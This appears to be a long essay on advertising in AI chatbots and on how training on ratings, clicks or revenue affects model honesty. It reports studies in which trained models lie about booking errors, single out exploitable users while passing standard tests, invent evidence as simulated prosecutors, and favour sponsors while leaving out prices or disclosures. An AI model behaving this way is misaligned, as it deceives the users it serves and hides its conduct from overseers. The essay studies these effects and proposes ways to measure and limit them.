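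In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those who rewarded encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the second setting willing to reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and to give everyone else sound advice. Suppose those 2% rate encouragement at 0.9 and sound advice at 0.4, while everyone else rates sound advice at 0.8. Giving sound advice to everyone earns an average rating of 0.792. Encouraging the 2% raises it to 0.802, which the operator would see as an improvement in satisfaction.

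Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original, because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the bad advice. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data hardly reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on those tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the error and instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather.

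Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, and real ones may be harder to exploit. They reply that their result needs only a small minority of users who reward bad advice. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) with human raters, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o episode suggests that the basic mechanism can operate in a real product, since a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped produce harmful flattery. But OpenAI described a model that flattered people in general, and there is no sign that it singled out vulnerable users.

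A chatbot can exploit individual users more easily than paid raters, because it often has a lot of information about its users and usually has none about the raters. LLM-Auction's answering model receives a profile of the user with every question, which would give it the information needed to treat easily persuaded people differently. Average ratings would be a poor way to check whether it does.

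### Ads that readers do not notice

Studies of ads in chatbot answers are small, and most measure what people say they prefer. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Tang and colleagues (2025) in which 179 participants used a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its replies. Participants often failed to recognise the ads and sometimes preferred the replies that didn't disclose them. Turner-Smith and colleagues report that a substantial share of readers missed the sponsorship even when the chatbot disclosed it.

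A reader who does not notice the advertising in an answer has no reason to dismiss the ad, mark down the answer or report lower trust. The satisfaction data would look the same as if the answer had contained no advertising, or better if the sponsored text was well written.

#### What LLMAdBench measured

*LLMAdBench* is more detailed and tests where an ad should go. Ai and colleagues took 258 real chatbot conversations and matched each answer with an ad of about 25 words. They made four versions of every answer, placing the ad before, early in, late in or after it. The answer stayed the same, and a language model adjusted the ad's wording to fit its surroundings. They produced each version with and without a "Sponsored" label.

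University students and researchers compared the versions in pairs and answered six questions about each pair, for 18,576 judgements in all. The paper is inconsistent about the number of people, giving 12 recruits in one place and about 30 for each label condition in another.

The researchers converted the choices into scores that add up to one across the four positions, so a position that people neither favour nor avoid gets 0.25. Ignoring ties, the ratio of two scores gives the odds that people choose one position over the other. The table shows the scores for ads without a label.

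| Position of the unlabelled ad | Easiest to notice | Most trustworthy, least manipulative | Most likely to get a click | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.802 | 0.117 | 0.288 | 0.132 |
| Early in the answer | 0.046 | 0.230 | 0.188 | 0.234 |
| Late in the answer | 0.017 | 0.374 | 0.199 | 0.352 |
| After the answer | 0.136 | 0.279 | 0.325 | 0.281 |

Without a label, people judged the ad most trustworthy late in the answer, where it was hardest to notice. Adding a label raised the trustworthiness score of an ad after the answer from 0.279 to 0.432 and lowered that of an ad late in the answer from 0.374 to 0.223. When these two positions were compared, people chose the late ad as more trustworthy 57% of the time without the label and 34% with it.

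The preference for late ads may reflect smooth writing more than concealment. Readers dislike interruptions, and participants almost always preferred the version they found more natural. They also knew that both versions contained an ad, because the questions were about it. Ordinary readers would not be told this, so the study probably understates how often they would miss an unlabelled ad.

A satisfaction score trained on these judgements would wrongly reward placing ads where in the answer readers notice them least. If an operator left its ads unlabelled and trained its model to please readers, the model would learn to put the ads there. Predicting human preferences more accurately wouldn't help, because the preferences themselves favour that position.

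Ai and colleagues trained a small model to predict the judgements. Its accuracy on unlabelled ads rose from 37% to 56%, while the best of the eight leading chat models they tested reached 50%. The chat models also gave inconsistent judgements on 31% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. Nearly all of them preferred the ad after the answer, with or without a label. The less accurate judges would arguably be safer to train on here, since an ad after the answer is easier to tell apart from the advice.

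Every version in *LLMAdBench* contains an ad, so the benchmark can show which ad people mind least but not whether they would have preferred no ad.

#### Scores without readers

GEM-Bench, which supplied the quality scores for LAMA and AdSteer, measures user satisfaction and engagement for answers with ads in them. According to Ai and colleagues' comparison of such resources, it contains no human preference data and doesn't examine disclosure. A measure like this can rank methods of inserting ads, but it can't detect harm from advertising if it counts the ad as part of a good answer, as the low scores of ad-free answers in LAMA's tests suggest.

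Human ratings of single ads have a different weakness, which is that raters often disagree. In the earlier click ratings that Turner-Smith and colleagues cite, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). People seem to agree more about pairs of answers, and Turner-Smith and colleagues' own evaluator matched 86% of the pairwise choices of five annotators. But agreement about which ad is more appealing doesn't show that either ad serves the reader.

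### OpenAI's trust figures

Six weeks into its American test, OpenAI reported that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", that users dismissed few of them, and that relevance was improving. The company published no figures, didn't define the trust metrics and didn't say whom it had compared.

If OpenAI compared users who saw ads with a random group who did not, the statement would be fairly good evidence that ads beside the answers cause no large, quick loss of trust. But a survey with too few people could miss a smaller loss. Suppose 70% of users say they trust ChatGPT, and a survey covers 10,000 people with ads and 10,000 without. If ads reduced trust by one percentage point, the survey would miss the drop about two times in three. Among 100 million users, that drop would be a million people. OpenAI has enough users for much larger samples, but it hasn't said how many it surveyed.

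Without a randomly assigned control group, the comparison would be much weaker. Subscribers to the more expensive tiers see no ads, but they differ from free users in income and in how they use ChatGPT. Free users who opt out of ads accept a lower message limit, which could itself affect their trust. A comparison with the weeks before the launch would also reflect any other changes to the product.

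A low dismissal rate could mean that users find the ads acceptable, ignore them, or don't think closing them is worth the effort. ChatGPT's ads are labelled and separate from the answer, so users can at least see what they are judging. The results are therefore some evidence of what users think of separate ads, but similar results would be much weaker evidence for native ads, which users may not notice.

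Trust figures also cannot show whether OpenAI is keeping its promise that ads don't influence its answers, because a user who believes the promise will report the same trust either way.

### When the system changes what people want

We have assumed so far that users have stable preferences, which a measure could capture or miss. But an assistant that people use for years might change those preferences.

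Suppose a walker would rate a $60 pair of boots at 8 and a $200 pair at 5. After a year of an assistant's answers that dwell on expensive equipment, she rates the cheap pair at 4 and the expensive pair at 9. If the assistant now recommends the expensive pair, any survey the operator runs will record a 9, although the advice deserves a 5 by her original tastes. An assistant that left her tastes alone and recommended the cheap pair would get an 8.

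Williams and colleagues' experiment includes a crude version of this problem. Some simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, and many more users chose the harmful action. The researchers call the set-up unrealistic. They noticed the harm because they had decided in advance which action was bad, but an operator has no equivalent list of bad choices for a product such as boots.

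Judging the assistant by the walker's original preferences would protect her from manipulation, but it would also count against good advice. Her preferences might have changed because she learned that the expensive boots prevent ankle injuries, which would be an improvement. Judging the assistant by her present preferences rewards any change that makes her easier to please.

Reflective endorsement covers how a user's answer was produced, so an operator could ask her whether she approves of the process that changed her mind. This works better than either of the other standards, because she could accept a change that came from learning about ankle injuries and reject one that came from the assistant's training on bids. But if the assistant has also changed how she feels about advertising, her approval is no longer independent of that process. Williams and colleagues, citing work on this problem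 by Carroll and others (2024), say it is unclear whether any proposed remedy is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

How often this happens is also uncertain. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023) in which changes to Facebook's and Instagram's ranking did not significantly change how hostile people felt towards political opponents over two weeks to three months. Political attitudes are probably more stable than tastes in products such as boots, which advertisers spend money to change. Milli and colleagues also point out that a ranking system affects whom people follow. Over time, the ranking therefore influences the time-ordered feed that they used as a baseline.

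An operator could at least find out whether ads had changed users' preferences by showing no ads to a random group of users and comparing their tastes with everyone else's. If walkers in that group rated the expensive boots at 5 after the same year, the operator would know that most of the new enthusiasm came from the ads. It would still be a matter of judgement whether that enthusiasm was good for the walkers who saw them.

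### What each measure can detect

The measures differ most in how they handle influence that the user can't see.

| Measure | An annoying ad | A purchase the user regrets | Influence the user cannot see | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Only if annoyed people click less | No, it counts as a success | No | No |
| Immediate ratings | Often | No | No | No |
| Delayed surveys | If the user remembers it | If the user finds out | No | No |
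| Judgements after disclosure | Yes | If the outcome is known by then | Yes, if the disclosure is accurate | Partly |
| Random ad-free group | If ratings or departures differ | If returns or complaints differ | If behaviour differs | Yes, but not whether the change is good |

Delayed surveys are the natural response to the GPT-4o failure. They would record the regret of the man with the damp bedroom if the plumber had visited before he replied. But the delay makes them less useful for training, because the operator may have released several new versions of the model by the time the replies arrive.

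A user who judged a reply after disclosure would know things he couldn't have worked out for himself. The operator could show him the reply again, explain that training had favoured replies that lead to a purchase, and show him the reply that a model without this training would have given. PILA would make this comparison easy because it keeps an ad-free original of each answer. For a model like LLM-Auction's, the operator would have to run a second model never trained on ad revenue.

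People may also mark down a good answer once they hear the word "advertising". Suppose the average rating falls from 4.2 to 3.1 after disclosure. To measure how much of the drop comes from dislike of the label, the operator could tell a random group of consenting volunteers the same thing about replies that advertising hadn't influenced. If their average rating falls from 4.2 to 3.4, the label accounts for 0.8 of the 1.1 points, and only 0.3 reflects something worse in the sponsored replies. The operator would have to correct the false disclosure afterwards, and some users would resent the experiment.

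The comparison with an ad-free group doesn't depend on users' opinions. Suppose 1.3 in every 1,000 people who ask about damp rooms buy a purifier when ads are shown, compared with 0.9 in a random group without ads. The difference is the effect of advertising, even if none of the buyers noticed it. An operator would need about 108,000 people in each group to detect a difference this small reliably, which is feasible for a large chatbot. Long-run experiments on ad load use groups like these.

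If ad revenue has shaped the answering model, users in the comparison group would still get answers from the model that learned to steer people towards purifiers, even with the ads hidden, and the comparison would understate the effect. The comparison group needs a model that was never trained on ad revenue, and the operator would have to keep that model up to date in every other way. This would be expensive for a company that introduced ads to cover its computing costs.

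Users' judgements after disclosure are too scarce and slow to serve as the main training reward, and training on them could also make them misleading. When Williams and colleagues asked their trained models to reason in writing before replying, the models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A model rewarded for approval after disclosure could learn to write replies that sound well-intentioned when the user hears how they came about. An operator that keeps these judgements out of training can use them to check whether ratings and clicks are still a reasonable guide to what users would endorse.

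## Whether training for sales and clicks makes models deceptive

A reader who believes a false claim has no reason to give the answer a bad rating. If false claims also get more clicks and sales, training on those signals could teach a model to make false claims. Researchers have tested this by training small models to persuade simulated audiences and then counting the models' false statements.

### Sales pitches, speeches and posts

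In the best-known experiment, reported in *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the audience using 20 personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona read two texts, commented on them and chose one.

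El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the text that most personas chose and discards the other. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the personas' comments, which can show which part of a pitch worked. For example, a shopper might say she liked knowing what a watch case is made of.

After training, the larger GPT-4o judged texts about 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. It flagged sales pitches involving conduct that consumer law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In speeches and posts, "disinformation" meant any number not in the source, such as when a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people and the article reported at least 78 deaths.

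### The size of the increases

The paper's abstract reports 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the last pair comes from a single trained model. The table gives results matched by model. "Contests won" is the share of choices that favoured the trained model's text over the untrained model's.

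| Task | Model and method | Contests won | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales | Llama, rejection | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
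| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% | −15% |
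| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

The abstract reports gains in percentage points above an even split and harms as relative changes, which makes the harms look larger. Llama with text feedback won 55.9% of its sales contests, 5.9 points above an even split, while its rate of flagged pitches rose by 0.3 points. The "sales" are shares of a forced choice, since every shopper had to buy one of the two products.

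The 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times. In two passes it flagged 26 pitches both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the other, where it flagged 18 before and 28 after. With counts this small, chance would often produce a difference of seven. The rise in Qwen's posts, from about 17 flagged texts to 49, is much too large to be due to chance, but Llama's posts became more accurate on the same task.

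El and Zou compared GPT-4o's judgements with human ones on 20 texts per question. The two agreed on 18 of the 20 sales pitches, which is reassuring about clear cases. But if GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, it would raise about ten false alarms in 1,024, roughly as many pitches as it flagged for Qwen before training. The check included only ten honest pitches, too few to rule this out.

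False claims also can't explain most of the gains. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the pitches from Llama with text feedback. Even if those pitches had won every contest, they would have added only 1.3 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9. By the same calculation, false claims explain at most 2.4 points of the 7.5-point gain for Qwen's posts. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, the models won mainly by writing more appealing text.

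The result also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with shoppers, voters and users described only by traits such as age, education and income. Flagged sales pitches rose by 18% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and disinformation in posts fell in three of the four cases.

### The objective, the audience or the fine-tuning

El and Zou blame the pursuit of competitive success. But they compare the trained models only with the untrained ones, so any further training might have had the same effect. Qwen's sales results give some reason to suspect this, because its flagged pitches rose from about 9 to 15 while its win rate barely moved. If the sales objective had caused the extra false claims, sales should have risen too, though the increase of six pitches could also be due to chance.

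Two controls would help separate these explanations. The researchers could pick the "winning" pitch by coin toss and otherwise train the model exactly as before. If flagged pitches rose just as much, the shoppers' choices would not be the cause. Training on a neutral task, such as summarising product descriptions accurately, would show whether any extra training on such text has the same effect.

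False claims may also have been less risky than usual with the simulated shoppers, who saw only the two pitches and could not discover that the silicone was made up. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may penalise fabrication.

People compared 49 pairs of pitches and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated 55.9%, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini is a fair guide to which pitch people like. But at a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would contain a flagged claim, so the test can't show whether people reward or punish false claims.

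In a real market, a false claim can also lose the seller money after the sale. Suppose 1,000 people see an honest pitch and 100 of them buy, earning the seller $5 each, or $500. A pitch with a false claim about silicone brings in 120 buyers and $600. If 30 of them return the product, and each return loses the seller the $5 plus $3 in postage, the seller is left with $360. Training on clicks or purchases would favour the false pitch, while training on profit after returns would favour the honest one.

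A reward that counts returns could discourage a model from falsely calling a case silicone, because buyers can feel the difference and return it. It would not discourage the health claim that LLM-Auction's trained model made, because nobody returns a vitamin supplement when deficiencies turn out not to be seasonal. Meta reported that AdLlama raised real clicks in a trial, but not whether the ads became less truthful.

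Baidu's experiments with search ads come closer to testing a truthfulness reward. Rewarding predicted conversions lowered the ads' combined score for accuracy, relevance and compliance, and rewarding those qualities as well reversed the drop. Because the score combines all three, it doesn't show how much of the drop came from false claims.

### A prosecutor who invents evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, found much larger effects. The researchers trained models to act as prosecutors in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey court. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether a claim had any basis. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus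 a small bonus for correct formatting.

Acting as a prosecutor, Qwen3-4B faced a juror who started at a 10% probability of guilt. It raised this probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Although its prompt asked it to be honest, it invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six afterwards. The trained model used false information in nearly all of these trials, compared with 73% of trials when the juror started at 50%.

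If this carries over to advertising, false claims should be most common where the honest case for a product is weak. For example, a model can sell a good pair of boots by describing them accurately, but few facts would help it sell an air purifier to a man whose bedroom is damp because of a leaking pipe.

The researchers also labelled the tactics in 8,800 trials and measured which ones were linked to higher probabilities of guilt, after controlling for the strength of each case. The tactics most strongly linked to success included false information, misrepresentation and telling the juror outright what to believe. Logical argument also worked well. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could favour whichever the model found first.

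The experiment overstates how well false claims work, because the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true and so had no reason to doubt an invented exhibit. Readers of ads are usually warier, though people who ask a trusted assistant for advice may be less wary than shoppers. The experiment would be more informative if the juror could ask to see the evidence.

Wei and colleagues first gave some models a list of forbidden tactics and trained them to imitate 614 trials in which the same model had used none of them. The average number of forbidden tactics per trial fell by 19% for the 4-billion-weight model and 27% for the 8-billion-weight one, so further training does not by itself raise misconduct. When the researchers then trained these models on the juror's beliefs alone, the forbidden tactics quickly came back.

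*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining models in simulation and warns of the same risk for agents trained to maximise financial gain.

### Whether the model can recognise its own inventions

Strictly speaking, a false claim is deceptive only if the model can tell that it lacks support. To test this, Wei and colleagues took 100 invented claims from each of three stages of training and asked the models whether each was true, given the evidence. The models recognised some of the claims as false, which the researchers count as deception, and accepted others as true, which suggests ordinary error. The models made more errors when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked the question on its own.

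Training made the models' invented claims more blatant and made them worse at spotting such claims. However, the tests contained only false claims, so a model that had simply become more inclined to answer "true" would also do worse on them.

The researchers then trained models to recognise fabricated evidence while still rewarding them for persuading the juror. The models became almost perfect at spotting false claims but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Recognising a falsehood therefore doesn't prevent a model from using it if training still rewards it.

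A direct penalty worked better. Wei and colleagues deducted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic that appeared in a trial, the same amount the model gained by raising the juror's belief by 30 points. The number of forbidden tactics fell by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. But the models' success in persuading the juror improved by only 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132% for models trained without the penalty and with a simpler prompt. Starting from honest demonstrations written by GPT-5.4-mini improved this trade-off, particularly for the larger model.

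The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced false or distorted evidence. This may be because the penalty counts kinds of tactic, so six invented exhibits lower the reward by the same amount as one. An operator that penalised false advertising this way would have the same problem and would do better to deduct points for each false claim.

False claims could explain only a small part of the gain in El and Zou's sales task, but most of the gain in the prosecutor task disappeared when the reward penalised dishonest tactics. The prosecutor often had a weak case and a juror who believed every exhibit. An advertiser with a decent product and a sceptical public would probably lose less by being honest than the prosecutor did.

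### Spread beyond the advertising task

The subtitle of *Moloch's Bargain* includes "emergent misalignment", a term that usually refers to a finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of unsafe examples can behave harmfully on unrelated tasks. El and Zou cite that work, but they tested each model only on the kind of task it was trained for, so their results cannot show whether a model trained to sell watch cases would give worse medical advice.

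Wei and colleagues tested whether the dishonesty that models learned as prosecutors carried over to two new roles, a seller persuading a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist persuading a patient to change habits. The models fabricated substantially more in these roles than they had before training, and the 8-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many false claims. But both new roles still involved persuasion, so this carry-over is weaker than the effect Betley and colleagues described.

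The risk depends on what else the model does. If a model only writes ad copy, misconduct that spread beyond ads would harm few people, because nobody asks it for advice. A model that both answers questions and earns ad revenue could also misbehave in conversations without ads. Researchers could test this by asking such a model ordinary questions, with no product to sell, before and after training for ad revenue. El and Zou cite a study in which a KL penalty, the usual safeguard against drift, reduced emergent misalignment but made the model perform worse, and the same may happen here.

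### Models told to favour a sponsor

An operator can also steer a model without training it, by adding a request to the system prompt, the instructions that users normally don't see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models this way. Each model played a travel assistant whose operator earned commission from certain airlines, and the prompt suggested favouring them. The user asked for help choosing between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price.

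Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

In another test, the user had already chosen a cheaper airline and asked the model to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about 90% of the time (the paper reports both 94% and 88%). Models rarely stated false facts about the flights, but some praised the sponsored flight more warmly or left out its price. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the relevant cases. When the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 still recommended it 71% of the time.

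Experiments with people suggest that this kind of steering works. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 participants chose ebooks. A fifth of the books were sponsored. People who used a conventional search page picked a sponsored book 22% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, while those who shopped through a language model picked one 61% of the time. Most did not detect the steering.

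### Asking for a table

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, reproduced the flight experiment on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's message asking for a neutral comparison table of every flight and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the rates fell to 1.0% for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models.

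Despite the paper's title, the table may not matter much, because the request also told the model how to choose. Asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without a table, cut the open models' rate to 2.4%. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser, without giving it a rule, left the rate at 20%. The user's explicit rule seems to account for most of the reduction.

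Such a rule works well for flights, where a user can compare prices and schedules. The man with the damp bedroom needs an explanation, and he can't choose one by comparing prices. If he asks for a table of air purifiers, he gets a fair comparison of products he doesn't need.

An operator-side instruction to serve only the customer lowered GPT-4o's sponsored rate from 45% to 26%. The user's request removed the sponsorship effect entirely, but only users who suspect a problem would think to make it.

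In a separate test, someone in financial distress asked for help while payday lenders were sponsors. Both OpenAI models mentioned a lender or a payday loan in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, so they include any replies that warned against such loans. Maier and colleagues estimated that error at under 2% after reading 30 replies, but even if none of the 30 contained a warning, the true error rate could be near 10%.

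In the reproduction, the sponsored rate for the same 1,000 replies was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which language model judged them. The reductions from the table request held under all three judges.

### Telling steering from a better match

Travel companies usually compare two versions of an assistant by how many bookings each one brings. Liu points out that this comparison doesn't show whether extra bookings come from steering or from better matches. Suppose a new assistant raises bookings from 100 to 103 per 1,000 visitors. The booking figures would be the same whether it had found three people hotels that suit them better or talked three people into hotels that pay a higher commission.

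Liu's TourMart method separates the effect of a model's message from the effect of a better match. A simulated traveller considers the same hotel and flight package twice, once after reading a message written by a model that knows about the commission and once after reading a bare list of facts. Only the message changes, so a better match can't explain any difference in bookings.

The simulated traveller scores how well the package seems to fit, how trustworthy and risky it seems, and how urgent the decision feels. A fixed formula then combines these scores with the price and the traveller's preferences. The formula caps the message's effect at 5% of the traveller's budget, so with a $2,000 budget, the message can make up for a shortfall of at most $100.

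In 143 cases, the sales message increased acceptances by 7.7 percentage points when a Qwen model played the traveller and by 3.5 points when a Llama model did. The Llama increase was too small to be statistically reliable with that many cases, but it became reliable, at 3.0 points, when Liu added more.

Liu suggests that a company could report the first figure as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That would overstate the effect, because the traveller was close to a decision in all 143 cases. If a third of real sessions were like this and the rest never changed, the figure would be about 2.6.

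A difference in acceptances doesn't prove dishonesty. A well-written and accurate message can persuade more people than a bare list, even if no commission is involved. A fairer comparison would use a message from the same model when it is instructed to satisfy the traveller. The remaining gap would show the effect of the commission more directly.

The same paired design would work for comparing a model trained on ad revenue with one that was not. Researchers could also check whether the claims were true and whether the product met the person's need, so that the result would not depend on clicks alone.

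### What instructed behaviour implies about trained behaviour

In experiments, today's assistants needed very little prompting to put a sponsor's interests ahead of the user's. The experiments don't show what the same models would do after training on ad revenue, which differs from prompting in several ways.

An instruction affects a conversation only while it is in the prompt. The operator can delete it, and an auditor with access to the prompt can read it. Training changes the model's weights, so the behaviour can persist after the ads and bids are gone, and nobody can find it by reading the prompt.

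Training can also tie advice to money more closely than an instruction does. When Maier and colleagues raised the company's stated commission from 1% to 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations changed by only a few percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. In LLM-Auction, by contrast, training on revenue made clicks rise with advertisers' bids.

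Instructed models mostly favoured sponsors through selection, emphasis and omission, and seldom stated falsehoods, whereas the trained prosecutors invented evidence. The tasks and models differ, so this doesn't prove that training makes a model more dishonest than instructions do. Still, neither a low rate of lying under instruction nor resistance to sponsors is a reliable guide to how a model will behave after training. Claude 4.5 Opus's 28% is for the model as Anthropic trained it, and further training on revenue could raise that figure.

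A model may also favour an interested party without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending on projects such as research, which would help the chief executive earn a bonus. The prompts told the models to be objective, and varied only in whom the models reported to. The bonus raised recommended cuts by 8.1 points on a 100-point scale among models reporting to the chief executive and by 4.3 points among those reporting to an outside auditor, a difference that is only borderline significant. A follow-up gave stronger evidence, with an effect of 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 when it went to another executive. If the same happens with advertising, a model could favour sponsors merely because it sees information about them, which is a reason to keep that information out of its prompt.

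It is unclear whether a user's request for a table would still work on a model trained for revenue. The prompts for Wei and colleagues' prosecutors explicitly listed forbidden tactics, but training on the outcome led the models to use them anyway. The models sometimes acknowledged the ban in their reasoning, then broke it in their arguments. However, they had the ban in their prompts during training, so they had practice ignoring it, whereas a request for a table would be new to the revenue-trained model. To test this, researchers could train a model on ad revenue, remove the airlines' sponsorship from its prompt and repeat the flight test with and without the request.

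## Whether long-run revenue limits the number of ads

Unlike the simulated shoppers and jurors in the experiments on deception, real users can stop clicking on ads or leave the service, and the platform loses money either way. A platform that plans far enough ahead should therefore show fewer ads than would earn the most today and avoid misleading ones. If this argument is right, an operator could train a model on long-run revenue and would need few separate terms in the training objective to protect users.

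### Two years of ads

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users and plans two years ahead. In the first year it earns $1,000 with a light ad load and $1,500 with a heavy one. The light load keeps every user, while the heavy load drives some away before the second year. In the second year the platform shows the heavy load to all remaining users, because it isn't planning for a third year. It also discounts later income, since it can use money today to pay bills or attract investors.

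| Share who leave | Discount rate | Total with a light first year | Total with a heavy first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | $2,429 | $2,643 |
| 40% | 5% | $2,429 | $2,357 |
| 40% | 50% | $2,000 | $2,100 |

The light load earns more only in the middle row, where many users leave and the platform values next year's income almost as much as this year's. Losing 40% of users is extreme, but smaller losses matter when the platform counts more years of future income. If each user would bring in $1.50 a year for ten more years and the platform did not discount at all, a heavy ad load in the first year would reduce total revenue once 3.3% of users left.

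### How Google's users learned to ignore ads

Users who stay can still respond to bad ads by no longer clicking on ads, which Google's engineers call ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the company measured this on its search page. Google gave two groups of users different ads for about three months and then showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicking came from what users had learned. Simply comparing users who see more ads with users who see fewer would mix this learned effect with the effect of the ads currently on the page.

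To track the learning over time, the engineers also compared the long-exposed group with a fresh group picked each day to see the new ads for that day only. They did this for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Users became more or less willing to click depending on the average quality of the ads they had seen, and their willingness approached its new level along an exponential curve. If half of the remaining change happened every 45 days (an invented rate), a two-week test would capture 19% of the eventual effect and a three-month study 75%.

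Google acted on these results in 2011 by changing its auction to put more weight on users' satisfaction after they click on an ad. It also cut the ad load on smartphones by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. This is the best evidence that long-run revenue can limit the number of ads, although Hohnhold and colleagues worked for Google and their summary gives no revenue figures. Critics asked whether the results only reflected the unusual people who keep the same browser cookies for months. The researchers replied that such a bias would be unlikely to vary so closely with ad quality.

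But the studies measured whether people were willing to click on ads, and people can keep trusting ads that serve them badly. The man with the damp bedroom might click just as readily on the next air purifier ad if he never found the leak.

### Pandora's 21-month experiment

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Pandora, an American internet radio service, tested whether ads drive people away altogether. The experiment covered almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned some of them to nine combinations of 3, 4 or 6 breaks an hour and 1, 1.5 or 2 ads a break, and kept everyone in the same group throughout. Some slots went unsold, and the experiment changed the ads only in the mobile app, so the groups differed less than planned. The group assigned the fewest ads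 heard 2.7 an hour, and the group assigned the most heard 5.0.

By the final month, one more ad per hour had reduced listening time by 2.1%. About 18% of that loss came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora, and the rest came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped using the service. Listeners cared mainly about the total number of ads, with at most a slight preference for short, frequent breaks.

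The effect of ads on Pandora listening took 12 to 15 months to level off. A 1% rise in ad load cut listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% at the end, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated the damage by a factor of three. OpenAI was six weeks into its test when it reported that ads had not affected trust in ChatGPT. The ads began in February 2026, so there has not been time for a comparison as long as Pandora's. OpenAI's announcements also don't give the number of ads a typical user sees, or compare how often people with and without ads come back.

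Even the full effect is small compared with the gain from more ads. The control group heard 3.6 ads an hour. One more raises that by 28% and lowers listening by 2%, so people hear about 25% more ads in total. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results, with the control group's listening set at 100:

listening = 107.6 − 2.08 × (ads per hour)

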